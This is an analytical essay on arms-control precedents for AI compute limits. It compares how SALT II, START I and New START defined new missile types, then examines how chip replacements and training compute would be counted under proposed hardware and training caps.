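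A broad definition of throw-weight could also work against the Soviet Union. If an existing type of ICBM carried a single re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight. This rule prevented a party from testing a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity. Counting more equipment as part of the SS-25's throw-weight reduced the warhead's share and could bring it below the required half.

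The two governments had no agreed figures for the SS-13's size or weight. The data base they had signed, which the American Presidency Project reprints, gave only the number of weapons on each side. Each side therefore applied the 5 percent rule to its own estimate of a missile designed two decades earlier. The Soviet Union had also encrypted more of its test data since 1981, and the Reagan administration complained that this interfered with verification. A gap of 50 percent is hard to explain as a small measurement error, so the American case looks stronger, but it relied on a baseline that Moscow had not accepted.

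The question lost its practical importance in 1991. START I (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) names every existing type of strategic missile, six American and twelve Soviet, and lists the SS-13 and SS-25 separately under their Soviet designations, RS-12 and RS-12M. START I did not restrict each side to one new ICBM, so the parties could list both missiles, and Moscow no longer had a reason to insist that they were the same type.

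### START I and New START

SALT II gave parties a reason to present a new missile as an old one, while START I gave them a reason to do the opposite. START I permitted new types, except for heavy missiles, but fixed the number of warheads attributed to each existing type so that its owner could not raise it. A new type got its own number, based mainly on how many re-entry vehicles it had carried in tests. A party that wanted more warheads on an old missile could therefore try to change it slightly and declare it new.

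START I's drafters responded by raising the threshold for length and launch weight from 5 to 10 percent, which made new-type status harder to obtain. According to the American commentary, they wanted a party to have to do significant engineering work and flight tests before it could claim a new type. Under START I, a missile 6 percent longer than its predecessor was still the old type, with the old number of warheads, though it would have been new under SALT II.

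A missile counted as a new type on the basis of throw-weight only if its throw-weight rose by at least 21 percent and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5 percent. The length condition gave inspectors a physical change to look for. Because a missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, the parties also required the owner to demonstrate the new throw-weight to a specified range.

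New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, reduced the thresholds to 3 percent and dropped weight as a criterion. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, another American commentary, explains that 3 percent is also the measurement tolerance for inspections and exhibitions. If an inspector's measurement was within 3 percent of the declared dimension, the missile counted as the declared type. A low threshold was safe because a party gained no extra warheads by declaring a new type. Inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles actually on a missile, and every deployed missile and warhead counted toward the overall limits.

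The table gives the change that made a missile a new type under each treaty.

| Feature | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any change | any change | any change |
| Liquid or solid propellant, in any stage | any change | any change | any change |
| Length of missile | more than 5% | 10% or more, without front section | more than 3%, without front section |
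| Length of first stage | not used | 10% or more | more than 3% |
| Diameter | more than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, first stage | more than 3%, first stage |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more | not used |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | increase of 21% or more, with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length | not used |
| Were new types allowed? | one light ICBM per side | yes, except heavy missiles | yes |

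SALT II applied these tests only to ICBMs, while START I and New START also applied them to submarine-launched missiles. To count as a new type under the two later treaties, a missile had to differ from every type its owner had already declared, though not necessarily in the same feature each time. Moving a submarine-launched missile into a silo did not make it a new type under START I.

The SS-25 shows how much the choice of features matters. If it did have 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13 and was otherwise identical, it would have been a new type under SALT II. Under START I, it would have been new only if the length of its first stage had also changed by 5 percent. Under New START, the extra throw-weight would have made no difference.

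START I also removed the advantage of testing a large new missile with one small warhead and adding more later. It set a minimum warhead count for a new type, even one tested with a single re-entry vehicle. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram re-entry vehicle would count as carrying four warheads, because 440 divided by 100 is 4.4.

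START I also required the owner to declare a missile a "variant" of its type if a dimension differed by more than 3 percent but by less than the new-type threshold. The other side thus learned of the change even though it did not affect the number of warheads.

### Commissions for doubtful cases

No list of features could cover every future missile or aircraft, so each treaty had a joint commission for doubtful cases. SALT II used the Standing Consultative Commission, which had already dealt with the SS-19. START I created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START created the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

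These commissions did useful work on questions where both sides wanted an answer. Under SALT II, the Standing Consultative Commission was to agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, keep the data base up to date, and settle the criteria for recognising a future heavy bomber. The START I commission had similar tasks. For example, if a party claimed a new type on the basis of launch weight, the other side could have the old and new missiles weighed, using a method the commission had to agree on before deployment began. The commission could also adjust details of the treaty, and one of its decisions changed a limit on launchers at space launch sites.

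Each commission consisted of representatives of the two governments, who could settle a question only by agreeing. A party accused of deploying an illegal missile could therefore reject the charge, and the commission could not overrule it. The Standing Consultative Commission, for example, could hear arguments about the SS-25 but could not impose a figure for the SS-13's throw-weight.

The rules that applied while the two sides disagreed were therefore important. START I prohibited a party from putting certain additional ICBM types on mobile launchers until the commission had agreed, so delay favoured the side that objected. It treated missiles with a "fundamentally new design" of front section, the part that holds the warheads, differently. The commission had to decide whether the 40 percent rule applied to them. Until it did, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry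 vehicles its owner had tested on it, and each side could have at most two types under this exception.

### New kinds of weapon and the end of New START

New START allowed modernisation and replacement except where another provision prohibited them. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons and introduce new types within the overall limits, which included 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. Because the treaty did not restrict new types, the parties no longer needed the extensive sharing of test data that START I had required, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side shared telemetry from at most five launches a year.

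The treaty distinguished a new type from a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm. A new type was still an ICBM, a submarine-launched missile or a heavy bomber, so the limits applied to it automatically. A new kind was a weapon of strategic range that fitted none of those definitions. If a party believed the other was developing a new kind, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The party deploying the weapon then had to try to resolve the question there, but did not have to delay deployment.

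Evans (2021), in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*, argued that Russia was exploiting these definitions to deploy important weapons that did not automatically count. He wanted the next treaty to cover weapons such as intercontinental torpedoes, intercontinental cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders. An intercontinental torpedo can be as dangerous as a missile, but it has no stages or throw-weight to compare with those of an existing type.

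Evans recommended using the new-kind rule against such weapons while New START lasted, and drafting tighter definitions for its successor. The American position in the negotiations suggests why a broader definition would have been difficult. The United States told Russia that it would not treat future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as new kinds if they fell outside the existing definitions, which left it some freedom to develop weapons that would not count. The negotiators also had little time. START I had less than eleven months to run when President Obama took office in January 2009, and Evans notes that the treaty had taken more than seven years to negotiate.

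Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

### What a tolerance rule requires

A tolerance rule such as "within 5 percent" has no definite meaning, for missiles or AI models, until the parties agree on the value to measure from. SALT II set a baseline date but no agreed dimensions or weights, so the two sides could accept the same percentage and still disagree about the SS-25. New START's database contained declared dimensions that inspectors could check against the missiles. Such figures are easier to agree on at signature, before either side has a stake in a particular figure.

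The feature also has to be stable, meaning that it is defined the same way for the old and new items and does not change for irrelevant reasons. START I and New START measured a missile's length without its front section, so rearranging the warheads would not by itself count as lengthening the missile. Throw-weight was less stable because it depended on the test's range and on which equipment was counted. A stable feature can still be a poor guide to military value. For example, better guidance could make a missile more effective without changing its length or diameter.

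Finally, the measurement error must be smaller than the tolerance. American volume estimates in the 1970s had a 10 percent error, so an unchanged missile could appear up to 22 percent larger than before (1.1 divided by 0.9). A missile that had grown by 20 percent could appear slightly smaller (1.08 against 1.10, if the new one was underestimated and the old one overestimated). A 5 percent rule applied to such estimates would produce false accusations and miss real violations. The parties can improve their measurements, as they did by admitting inspectors, or accept a wider tolerance and the growth it allows.

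## Replacing chips under a limit on hardware

Chip makers publish the speed, memory and power rating of each product, so parties to a hardware cap could agree on a baseline far more easily than the United States and the Soviet Union could for the SS-13. Choosing which of those figures to use is harder, because each new generation of chips improves some much more than others. A replacement that is equal on one measure can be several times better on another.

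### Possible units

The simplest unit is the number of chips, but a cap that uses it has to define "chip". Nvidia's H100 has a single logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia's 2026 chip, the Rubin, has two in one package, according to AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. A chip count also leaves out speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

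A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. With fewer bits, a chip calculates faster but less exactly. American export regulators therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 either way.

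H100-equivalents express the same information in a more familiar unit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) used them to describe the world's stock of AI chips. The count still depends on which performance measure is used, because a new chip can equal four H100s at one precision and nine at another.

A cap could also limit a site's total electric power. This limit would apply regardless of which chips the site holds, but computing power could still grow as chips become more efficient. Alternatively, a cap could limit memory or bandwidth (how fast a chip reads from its memory or exchanges data with other chips).

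### Three ways to replace 100,000 H100s

The party under a freeze owns 100,000 H100s at a site that draws about 100 megawatts. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high. A party that declared its old chips' speed with sparsity and their replacements' speed without it would halve the apparent speedup.

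Suppose the party replaces its H100s with Rubins. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, a Rubin performs 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP at 8 bits is 140,000. The party can install the same number of chips, the same total TPP, or as many Rubins as its power supply allows. For the last option, Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubins.

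The table compares each new fleet with the old one. The last row assumes the same 40 percent utilisation throughout.

| Measure | Old fleet: 100,000 H100s | One for one: 100,000 Rubins | Equal TPP: 11,314 Rubins | Equal power: 40,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 4.0 times | 0.46 times | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit speed | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 8.8 times | 1.0 times | 3.5 times |
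| TPP | 1.58 billion | 8.8 times | 1.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Memory | 8 petabytes | 3.6 times | 0.41 times | 1.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 335 petabytes/s | 6.6 times | 0.74 times | 2.6 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 90 petabytes/s | 4.0 times | 0.45 times | 1.6 times |
| Site power | 100 MW | 2.5 times | 0.28 times | 1.0 times |
| Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits | 146 days | 36 days | 320 days | 90 days |

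The party ends up with anything from 11,314 to 100,000 new chips, depending on what the cap measures. If the cap counts chips, a one-for-one swap is a replacement, even though the party can then train four models of the old size in the time it used to need for one. Under a TPP cap, the party can have only one new chip for every nine old ones, and at 16 bits its training speed falls by more than half. Under a power cap, it gains three and a half times the TPP without drawing more electricity, and it could gain again with the next generation of chips.

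The power figures are the least certain. AgentWiki, an unofficial source, rates a Rubin at about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with a maximum of 0.7 kilowatts for an H100. At those ratings, the party could install between 30,400 and 38,900 Rubins with the same total chip power, slightly fewer than the estimate based on Nvidia's site specification.

Specification sheets also overstate some practical gains. Nvidia (2026) advertised that Rubin systems could train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in a November benchmark, a Rubin trained up to twice as fast as a GB300, the best chip of the previous generation. The workloads may differ, and Nvidia expects software to improve the benchmark result. This favours basing a cap on the published rating rather than a benchmark,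 because the rating stays the same when engineers raise the benchmark score of chips already in place.

If the cap counts chips, even ordinary repairs can increase a fleet's computing power. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder, so identical replacements may become hard to find. If 1,000 of the party's H100s fail and it installs 1,000 Rubins, it still has 100,000 chips but 7.8 percent more TPP. If the replacements had to match the TPP of the failed chips, it could install only 113 Rubins. The party could avoid the problem by storing spare H100s under seal, as Iran did with its surplus centrifuges.

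### Low-precision arithmetic

Designers of recent chips have devoted more of the silicon to arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. A Rubin is four times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits and nearly nine times as fast at 8 bits. It also offers 4-bit arithmetic for training, which the H100 lacks. This runs at 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, almost 18 times the speed of the H100's fastest mode.

A cap on 16-bit FLOP/s would therefore let the party buy 24,750 Rubins, with more than twice the TPP of its old fleet. The American TPP rule avoids this problem by using the highest value a chip reaches at any precision. Under that rule, a Rubin counts as 140,000 TPP, although its 16-bit arithmetic alone would give 64,000.

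TPP has its own weakness, because it treats one 8-bit operation as equal to two 4-bit ones. That is fair if a 4-bit operation is half as useful. But if developers learn to train equally good models with 4-bit numbers, a party that swapped chips at equal TPP could double its number of useful operations. In December 2025 IFP judged that most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. Older chips can already get part of the benefit when running models, by storing the weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8.

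Nvidia also quotes a higher 4-bit speed for inference, 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying that by four bits would give a Rubin a TPP of 200,000. AgentWiki mentions hardware that compresses data as the chip works, which probably accounts for the difference. The American formula leaves out gains from sparsity, and a treaty would need to specify whether gains from compression are left out too.

### Memory and links in inference

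To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip running a model has to read the model's weights and its stored data on the conversation so far from memory. With few users, this reading takes longer than the multiplication, so a faster processor spends more time waiting. In training, the chip handles many tokens together and does much more arithmetic per read. IFP therefore treats FLOP/s as the main guide to training performance and memory bandwidth as the main guide to inference performance.

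A TPP cap can miss gains from better memory. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, but six stacks of newer memory instead of five of an older kind. A party that replaces its H100s with the same number of H200s can therefore serve more users without raising its TPP.

In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to address this problem. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), describes the method. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, where each request involves 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens.

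By this measure, the inference capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, supplied about 73 percent of the inference capacity but half of the peak speed.

In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 matches eight H200s at inference and each chip in the Rubin system matches about 2.2 GB300s, so one Rubin matches about 17.6 H200s. The 11,314 Rubins in the equal-TPP swap would match about 199,000 H200s. If the party had owned 100,000 H200s, the swap would have doubled its inference capacity at constant TPP. If it had owned H100s, which have less memory, the gain would probably be larger. The new fleet has less total memory bandwidth than the old one, so the gain must come from something else, most likely from using numbers with fewer bits and from fast links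 that let 72 Rubins work as one machine.

But the index would be hard to write into a treaty. It estimates potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Other workloads also give very different ratios between chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41, whereas Epoch AI's model gives eight.

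Koparkar's provisional figures for Kimi K3 work out to 28 times as many tokens per Rubin as per GB300, compared with 2.2 times in Epoch AI's figures. Koparkar's comparison required every user to receive at least 50 tokens a second, and at that speed the GB300 system served only 48 requests at a time. If the minimum speed were lower, the GB300 could probably serve more users and narrow the gap. Nvidia has an interest in choosing a test that favours its new product, but any fixed workload would favour some designs over others.

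Capping memory bandwidth alone would not solve the problem either. The Groq 3 LPX, an inference system that Nvidia also sells, keeps its data on the processor chips instead of in separate memory stacks. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a rack of 256 such chips has the same TPP as about 159 H100s, but 75 times their memory bandwidth and one hundredth of their memory. Replacing those H100s with the rack would therefore count as a large expansion under a bandwidth cap and a large reduction under a memory cap.

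### The 16-H100 limit

Scher and colleagues state their limit on unmonitored hardware in TPP. They define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is 15,840 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 253,440 TPP. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP.

The definition of a cluster also has to stop an owner from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they are networked to work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it. The bandwidth condition is strict, since a single H100's link to its neighbours carries 7,200 gigabits per second. An owner who spread the chips over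 several buildings would have to use very slow connections or declare them all.

Because the limit is set in TPP, the rule works sensibly for replacements. If one of 16 H100s fails and the owner replaces it with a Rubin, the group's total rises to 377,600 TPP and the owner has to move the group to a monitored facility. A Rubin by itself is below the limit, but two together exceed it.

The definition is ambiguous, though, because it describes an H100-equivalent as either 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or 15,840 TPP. The two are the same for an H100, but a Rubin counts as 4.0 H100s by the first and 8.8 by the second. An owner could claim that three Rubins are within the limit because their 16-bit speed equals that of only 12 H100s. The reference to summed TPP rules out that claim, and the drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the 16-bit figure.

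### American limits stated in computing power

The closest precedent for a national limit in TPP is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to control exports of AI chips. It left 18 close allies largely free to buy chips and kept the existing bans on countries such as China. Most other countries received an allocation of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, on top of exemptions for small orders and approved companies. That was enough for roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 5,600 Rubins. The number of chips a country could import under its allocation would automatically fall as it switched to faster ones.

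The allocation covered exports over three years, not the chips a country had in use at any one time. Scrapping old chips would not have restored any of the allocation, so every upgrade would have used up more of it. Under a cap on the party's fleet, retiring an H100 would instead free 15,840 TPP for new chips.

The allocations were never tested. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It objected to the bureaucracy and to the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier, but it did not object to TPP, and regulators kept using the measure. In January 2026 they opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit prevents a chip maker from satisfying the rule by holding down the processor's speed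 and adding much faster memory.

A limit on the chips a party owns or imports can miss the chips it rents. After the United States restricted sales to China, many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Under a hardware cap, a party could retire its H100s, rent newer chips and report fewer chips, unless the rules also counted rented capacity.

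Export regulators had earlier and longer experience with computers in general. In the 1990s they rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a composite figure based on each processor's speed and word length. In 1996 an exporter could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Russia or China without a licence. By 2002 the threshold had risen in several steps to 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 level. Ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the limits, and manufacturers argued that it made no sense to control products anyone could buy.

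Buyers could also link several permitted computers into a more powerful one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective, partly for this reason. The networking test in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent the same workaround.

In 2006 regulators replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives extra weight to processors suited to scientific work. They later raised the threshold for this measure several times too. The measure made sense for simulating weather or nuclear explosions, but it is nearly useless for AI chips. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, a Rubin performs 33 trillion FLOP/s and an H100 performs 34 trillion, so the one-for-one swap would slightly reduce the fleet's measured performance.

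Raising the thresholds was reasonable for export controls, which aimed to keep rivals behind the United States while the whole market advanced. But a cap is supposed to hold an absolute level. If its administrators raised the limit each time faster chips became common, they would be approving an expansion and should have to acknowledge it as one.

Export law also has a usable definition of a repair. Its exemption for replacement parts excludes any item that improves the performance or capability of the equipment it goes into. By that standard, replacing an H100 with a new H100 is a repair, while replacing it with a Rubin is an upgrade.

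### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of replacement. Their "hardwired pause" would change what chips can do to stop the training of new frontier models, the most capable ones, for about ten years. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the plan in a newspaper article that appeared in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

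The United States, China and preferably other states would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training. Once enough inference-only chips were available, the states would phase out the old chips. They could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

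One way to make such a chip is to build an approved model's structure and weights into the circuits. Training consists of adjusting weights, so a chip whose weights are physically fixed cannot train the model it holds. Other designs could leave the weights changeable but restrict operations that training requires. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday said the chips could be set up to run only models that had passed safety standards. Companies already make model-specific chips, but demand is low because new models soon make them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

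If the cap is meant to limit training, there is a good case that a party does not expand when it replaces all its H100s with inference-only chips that have a Rubin's inference speed. The party can no longer train a successor, however fast the new chips run the old model. A plain TPP cap would wrongly count the swap as expansion, because it would give the new chips a high rating even though the party had given up its training capacity. A chip with fixed weights might not have a meaningful TPP, since it can't multiply arbitrary numbers. The agreement would have to treat inference-only chips as a new type with their own limit.

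They would need that limit because the party's ability to use AI would grow. According to Epoch AI's model, a one-for-one swap to chips of that speed would raise inference capacity more than seventeenfold, and the party could also use its former training chips to serve users. It could run many more copies of the old model or let each copy work longer on a problem, which can improve the answers. If a cap is meant to limit the total work AI does, this replacement is a very large expansion.

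Some inference also contributes to training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so a party could run it on programmable inference-only chips and use a small number of training-capable chips to adjust the weights. Chips with fixed weights would be less useful for this, because they would keep producing attempts from the original model after the developer had updated it on other chips. They could still produce text for training a different model.

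The old chips are a further difficulty because, under the plan, the party receives new chips before it gives up all the old ones. The plan calls for monitoring the old chips in the meantime, but concedes that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing stocks. Fithian argues that cheating would have to be on a huge scale, since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. But the same training takes fewer chips with each generation. A party that concealed 11,314 Rubins would keep all the 8-bit training speed of its original 100,000 H100s.

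It also matters how hard the restriction is to remove. If the owner could unlock an inference-only chip with new software, they would still have training capacity in reserve after the swap, much as the salvaged American silos could in principle have held missiles again. A chip with its weights built into the silicon would meet the standard that the 1974 SALT protocol set for dismantled launchers, because the owner would need a new chip to train anything. It is safer to count a chip that relies on a software lock as a training chip, at its full TPP.

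## Counting training compute for a model and its successors

A cap on training compute prevents a party from getting around a hardware limit by running its chips for longer. Training compute has an exact meaning only if a rule states what to include, because the final training run is only part of the work. Developers also run experiments, abandon runs that go wrong and use older models to write training data, and including all this can make the total far higher.

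### Two ways to estimate the total

For a dense language model, which uses all of its weights (also called parameters) for every token, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and get about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, the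 formula should count only the weights in use.

The other estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as in the earlier calculation for the party's 100,000 H100s. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The two methods often give different figures for the same model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Records of chip use tend to include everything the chips did, such as work lost in a crash, while the formula covers only the tokens in the successful run. The study would require developers to report both figures and use their geometric mean,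 the square root of their product. When one figure is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18 percent above the lower one.

The European Commission lets developers choose a method and accepts an honest estimate with an error of up to 30 percent. That is accurate enough to sort models whose training compute differs by factors of ten, but not to compare a successor with its predecessor. If a party reports 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for both, the old model could have used 3.5 × 10²⁶ and the new one 6.5 × 10²⁶, or 86 percent more. A cap would need to prescribe one method for both models.

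### What to include

The AI Act counts compute used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". For the most advanced models, the European Commission takes this to mean all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Some of the exceptions would suit a cap, and others would weaken it.

If a developer abandons a training run and starts again from random weights, its staff may have learned something from the failed run, but the FLOP used in it did not shape the final model. The Commission leaves out computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", which seems to cover such a run. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the FLOP used before that copy was saved shaped the final weights and should count.

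The same exception covers exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. An experiment can benefit many later models, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. But if experiments never count, a party can use as much compute on them as it likes unless a separate limit covers research computing. The Commission also leaves out safety tests and other evaluations. A cap should do the same, because if tests counted, a developer could train a larger model by testing it less.

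Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, including for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. Under a cap, this exclusion would be a loophole, because a party could publish its own synthetic data to remove the computing from its total. The cap should count the computing for any data that a party generated for its own training, published or not. Erben and colleagues would exclude more. They count synthetic data only if it depends on the current state of the model in training, which leaves out data that a developer could reuse for other models.

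In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than updating its weights. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. The compute used to generate attempts should therefore count as training compute, even though it is technically inference.

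Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and 3.5 × 10²³ to fine-tune on example answers, or about 1 percent as much. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total. For the frozen party's model, 20 percent is 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the entire threshold for a "frontier model" in *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

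Distillation means training one model, often a smaller one, to imitate another. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the "parent" model. This makes sense for an ordinary product, since a small model for phones would otherwise count as being as large as the model it learned from. It is also fairly safe under a cap if the parent was itself within the limit. But a party could distil an uncapped model from abroad, or distil repeatedly, with each generation learning from the last and adding its own full allowance of training. A cap could address the use of uncapped models by allowing only parents that comply with it. Repeated distillation is harder to prevent without counting the parent's compute.

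Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the training compute of the models being merged, so merging two models of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each produces one that counts as 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues object that capabilities don't increase in proportion, so a simple sum may discourage a useful technique. The sum is still the better rule for a cap, because without it a party could train any number of models just below the limit and combine them. A pretraining run shared by the models needs to count only once.

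### One successor, four totals

Suppose the cap allows 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per model, the amount a party used to train its existing model. The party then trains a successor from random weights, and the old model writes some of the training text. The table shows the total under four counting rules. All figures are hypothetical and in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Item | Weight adjustments only | Items named in SB 53 | EU cumulative count | Whole project |
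|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: producing attempts | not counted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unpublished synthetic data | not counted | not counted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abandoned run | not counted | not counted | not counted | 0.6 |
| Experiments | not counted | not counted | not counted | 0.8 |
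| **Total** | **3.9** | **4.7** | **5.2** | **6.6** |

The successor is below the limit under the two narrower rules and above it under the other two. If the count also included the old model's training, because that model wrote some of the data, the total would be 11.6 × 10²⁶, more than twice the limit.

The European Commission uses the narrowest rule for general-purpose models outside the most advanced group. The column for SB 53 depends on a literal reading of the law, which lists some things that the total "shall include" and does not mention synthetic data. The EU result is also less clear than it looks, because the successor exceeds the limit by only 4 percent, and an honest estimate of 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still be within the Commission's 30 percent margin.

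A party that knows the rule can also plan around it by doing less pretraining and more of whatever the rule leaves out, and the successor might be just as capable. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to comply technically while avoiding its purpose. They recommend counting a technique unless there is a clear reason to exclude it, so that new methods don't start out exempt.

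### Rules for modified models

A party can also build a successor by training its old model further. The relevant rules in Europe, California and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lead to very different results for the frozen party's model. The European and Californian rules trigger legal duties, such as assessing risks and publishing reports, but do not prohibit anything.

How the EU treats further training of a model depends on who does it. If the original developer does it, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds. A model's "lifecycle" begins with its large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same company. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The Commission's indicative test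 is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of the training compute for the frozen party's model is about 1.67 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 49 days on all 100,000 H100s. The Commission made the test relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes proportionally more compute. A company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took must instead use a fixed threshold, which for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is one fiftieth of the relative threshold for the party's model, so whether the modified model counts as new could depend on whether the party has disclosed its training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the test as forward-looking.

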